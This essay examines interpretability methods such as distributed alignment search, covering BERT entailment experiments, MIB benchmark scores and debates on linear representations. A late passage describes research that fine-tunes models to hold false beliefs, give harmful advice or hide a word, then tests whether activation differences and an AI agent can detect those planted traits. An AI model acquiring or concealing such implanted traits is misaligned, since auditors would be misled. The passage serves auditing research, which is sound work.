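Ranking methods by IIA doesn't show whether any of them is right. Geiger and colleagues ran into this problem in the second experiment of the original DAS paper, on a version of BERT that they had fine-tuned for one task. The model is given two sentences that differ in a single word and has to decide whether the first makes the second true.

If a man is talking to someone in a taxi, then he is talking to someone in a car. Negation reverses the direction of entailment, because people who are not playing sitars may still be playing other instruments. The proposed algorithm stores two truth values, one for whether the first word entails the second and one for whether the sentences contain a negation. If there is a negation, the algorithm reverses the first value.

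The fine-tuned model made no mistakes. In layer 9, with 256 dimensions for each variable, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, the same score as on hierarchical equality. Geiger and colleagues then searched the entailment subspace for the identity of one of the words. This search scored 0.97 to 0.98, whereas the equivalent search of the equality subspace for the first object had scored at chance.

They concluded that the apparent truth value was a "data structure" containing two words. The first test couldn't reveal this because copying a truth value and copying both words would change the answer in the same way. Suppose the base has the words "taxi" and "car", and the source has "animal" and "dog". A taxi is a car, but an animal need not be a dog, so copying the truth value should reverse the answer. Copying both words also reverses it, because later layers then compare "animal" with "dog". A researcher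 who stopped at the score of 1.00 would have given the same account of both networks, although one may have finished the comparison and the other may not have begun it.

The evidence for stored words is weaker than a score of 0.98 suggests. To keep the right answer clear, Geiger and colleagues chose each copied word so that it was either more general or more specific than the word it would be paired with in the base. A word such as "animal" is usually the more general word in a pair. If we copy it from "cat" and "animal" into a base that begins with "dog", both the source pair and the new pair are entailments, so copying only the truth value would give the same result.

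The two accounts disagree only for words that are general in one pair and specific in the other, such as "dog" when it is copied from the pair "animal" and "dog" into a base that begins with "poodle". If such cases were rare, a subspace that held only a truth value could also score well. This wouldn't work on hierarchical equality, because the relation in the source's first pair doesn't help to predict whether its first object matches the base's second object. Reporting the score separately for words like "dog" would show how much of the contrast between the two networks is real.

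The search missed a solution here as well. Geiger and colleagues searched all of layer 9 for 128 dimensions that represent the word, and the ones they found scored 0.93. But the second search had found 128 dimensions that scored 0.98 inside the entailment subspace, which is itself part of layer 9. Memorisation is also a bigger risk than on the toy task. A rotation of 768 activations has about 295,000 angles, but the experiment on both variables had only 24,000 training interventions. The toy experiment had far more interventions than angles.

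### What the toy task leaves out

Researchers have searched both small and large networks for the carry used in addition, which makes it a useful test of what changes with size. DAS found the carries almost perfectly in the binary addition network. In MIB, DAS scored 66 per cent at its best layer in Llama and 37 per cent at its best layer in Gemma. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as no better than chance.

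The small network's design forces it to keep track of the carries, but Llama reads each number as a single token and may add the numbers without representing a carry separately. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that these models may have no carry variable, or may encode it in a way that linear methods miss. A low score on hierarchical equality may mean that a good method was applied to the wrong layer, but in a language model it may also mean that the variable doesn't exist.

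A language model also uses the same activations for many tasks. The representation of "Paris" has to support questions about its country, its continent and its language. MIB tests whether a method can change one of these without disturbing the others. Half of the prompts ask about the swapped attribute, and the answers to the other half should stay the same. A method that changes nothing therefore scores about 50 per cent if the swapped values differ.

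DAS scored 67 per cent for a city's country in Gemma's best layer and 61 per cent in Llama's. It did better on the continent, with 84 per cent in Gemma and 77 per cent in Llama. A city's country, continent and language are closely related, so separating them is much harder than separating two relations between random vectors. The toy network also performs only one task, so a swap can damage unrelated information without lowering the score.

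Natural inputs seem to be a smaller obstacle, at least in the one comparison that MIB allows. Its colour questions come from a template, while its science questions come from an existing test. DAS's best-layer score for the answer's position fell from 96 per cent on the colour questions to 88 per cent on the science questions in Gemma, and from 93 to 84 per cent in Llama. Not all of the other methods scored lower on the science questions.

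This success covers only the last and easiest part of answering a science question. The algorithm in MIB takes the position of the right answer from a table that lists it for every input, then looks up the letter at that position. Mueller and colleagues deliberately left out how the model gets from the question to the position, to focus on how it retrieves the letter. The model uses its knowledge of science in the step they left out. Hierarchical equality starts with a complete one-line algorithm, but nobody has written down an algorithm for this step that a method like DAS could test.

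### Do large models encode variables linearly?

DAS can find a variable only if some rotation isolates it, as one did for the equality relations in the first layer of the toy network. Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies of language models that also assume that variables are represented linearly, covering sentiment, factual recall, syntax and several other topics. They write that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. Their clearest example of a non-linear representation is one that Csordás and colleagues found in small networks trained to repeat sequences.

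In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues instead cite "growing evidence" that neural networks encode information non-linearly, which they think justifies more flexible maps. Some of that evidence is weak support for a claim about large models. One work they cite is the same study of small networks. Another is MIB, where non-linear encoding is only one of two explanations for the failure to find the carry.

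The two sides also don't always mean the same thing by "linear". Geiger, Harding and Icard mention that language models have features that need several dimensions but are still linear in their sense. A simple example is a number represented as a position on a circle, as in the Clock algorithm. No single direction stores the number, but a rotation can isolate the plane that contains the circle, and DAS can then swap both coordinates together. Someone who expects one direction per variable would still call this non-linear.

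More experiments with the same methods won't settle the disagreement. Researchers have mostly searched with linear maps, so they would have missed any variable that a linear map can't isolate. A flexible map could find such a variable, but it can also succeed when there is nothing to find, as flexible maps did on untrained Pythia models. If the alignments aren't parasites, the high scores for the answer's position on held-out questions are good evidence that some variables in language models are close to linear, but not that most are.

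### Testbeds between the toy and the real model

Researchers can narrow the gap by keeping the task and using a more realistic network. In 2024, Michael Lepori and colleagues studied vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, on a picture version of relational matching, where the model has to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. They found that earlier layers mostly extract the features of each object and later layers compare the objects.

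The toy network has no equivalent of the first stage, because the experimenter supplies every object as a separate vector. A vision transformer has to find the objects itself, and an interpretability method has to deal with activations shaped by training on many other images. But the algorithm inside a trained vision transformer is no better known than the one inside a trained toy network.

The other approach is to fine-tune a language model on a narrow set of examples until it has a known trait, such as a false belief, and then test whether interpretability methods can discover that trait. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that such models may be unrealistically easy to interpret.

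Minder and colleagues examined 33 fine-tuned models, based on seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on made-up documents containing false facts, for example about baking cakes. The others were trained to give harmful advice, express a love of cats, or play a game in which they had to hide a word. The researchers ran each model and its original on the first few tokens of 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference between their activations in the middle layer. They then used a tool to turn this average difference into related words. For the baking model, the words included "culinary".

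Next they gave these results to an AI agent, let it send the models five prompts, and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. It identified the general purpose in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 39 per cent for an agent that had 50 prompts but not the results. Broad training for chat left little or no trace of this kind.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. All the fine-tuning examples share a subject, so the model can reduce its errors by keeping that subject active all the time. When the researchers removed the trace, models did worse on their fine-tuning data, but two of the three models they tested this way did better on ordinary text.

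Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably, even with only one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning examples. With equal amounts of each, the agent's grades no longer averaged above 2 out of 5. But some models then learned the false facts less well, including Llama 3.2 1B, which lost its traces quickly.

A method could therefore do well on narrowly fine-tuned models by picking up a constant trace of the fine-tuning, but fail on a model that acquired the same trait in ordinary training. The BERT model in the DAS paper was also narrowly fine-tuned, on 10,000 examples of a single kind, so its clean alignment may be partly due to that training.

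Methods like DAS face a further difficulty that mixing in other text doesn't remove. Researchers wrote the documents, so they know the baking model learned to recommend an oven temperature of 450 degrees, but they don't know which intermediate variables lead it to that answer. They can therefore use models of this kind to test whether a method detects what changed in training, but not whether it finds the right algorithm.
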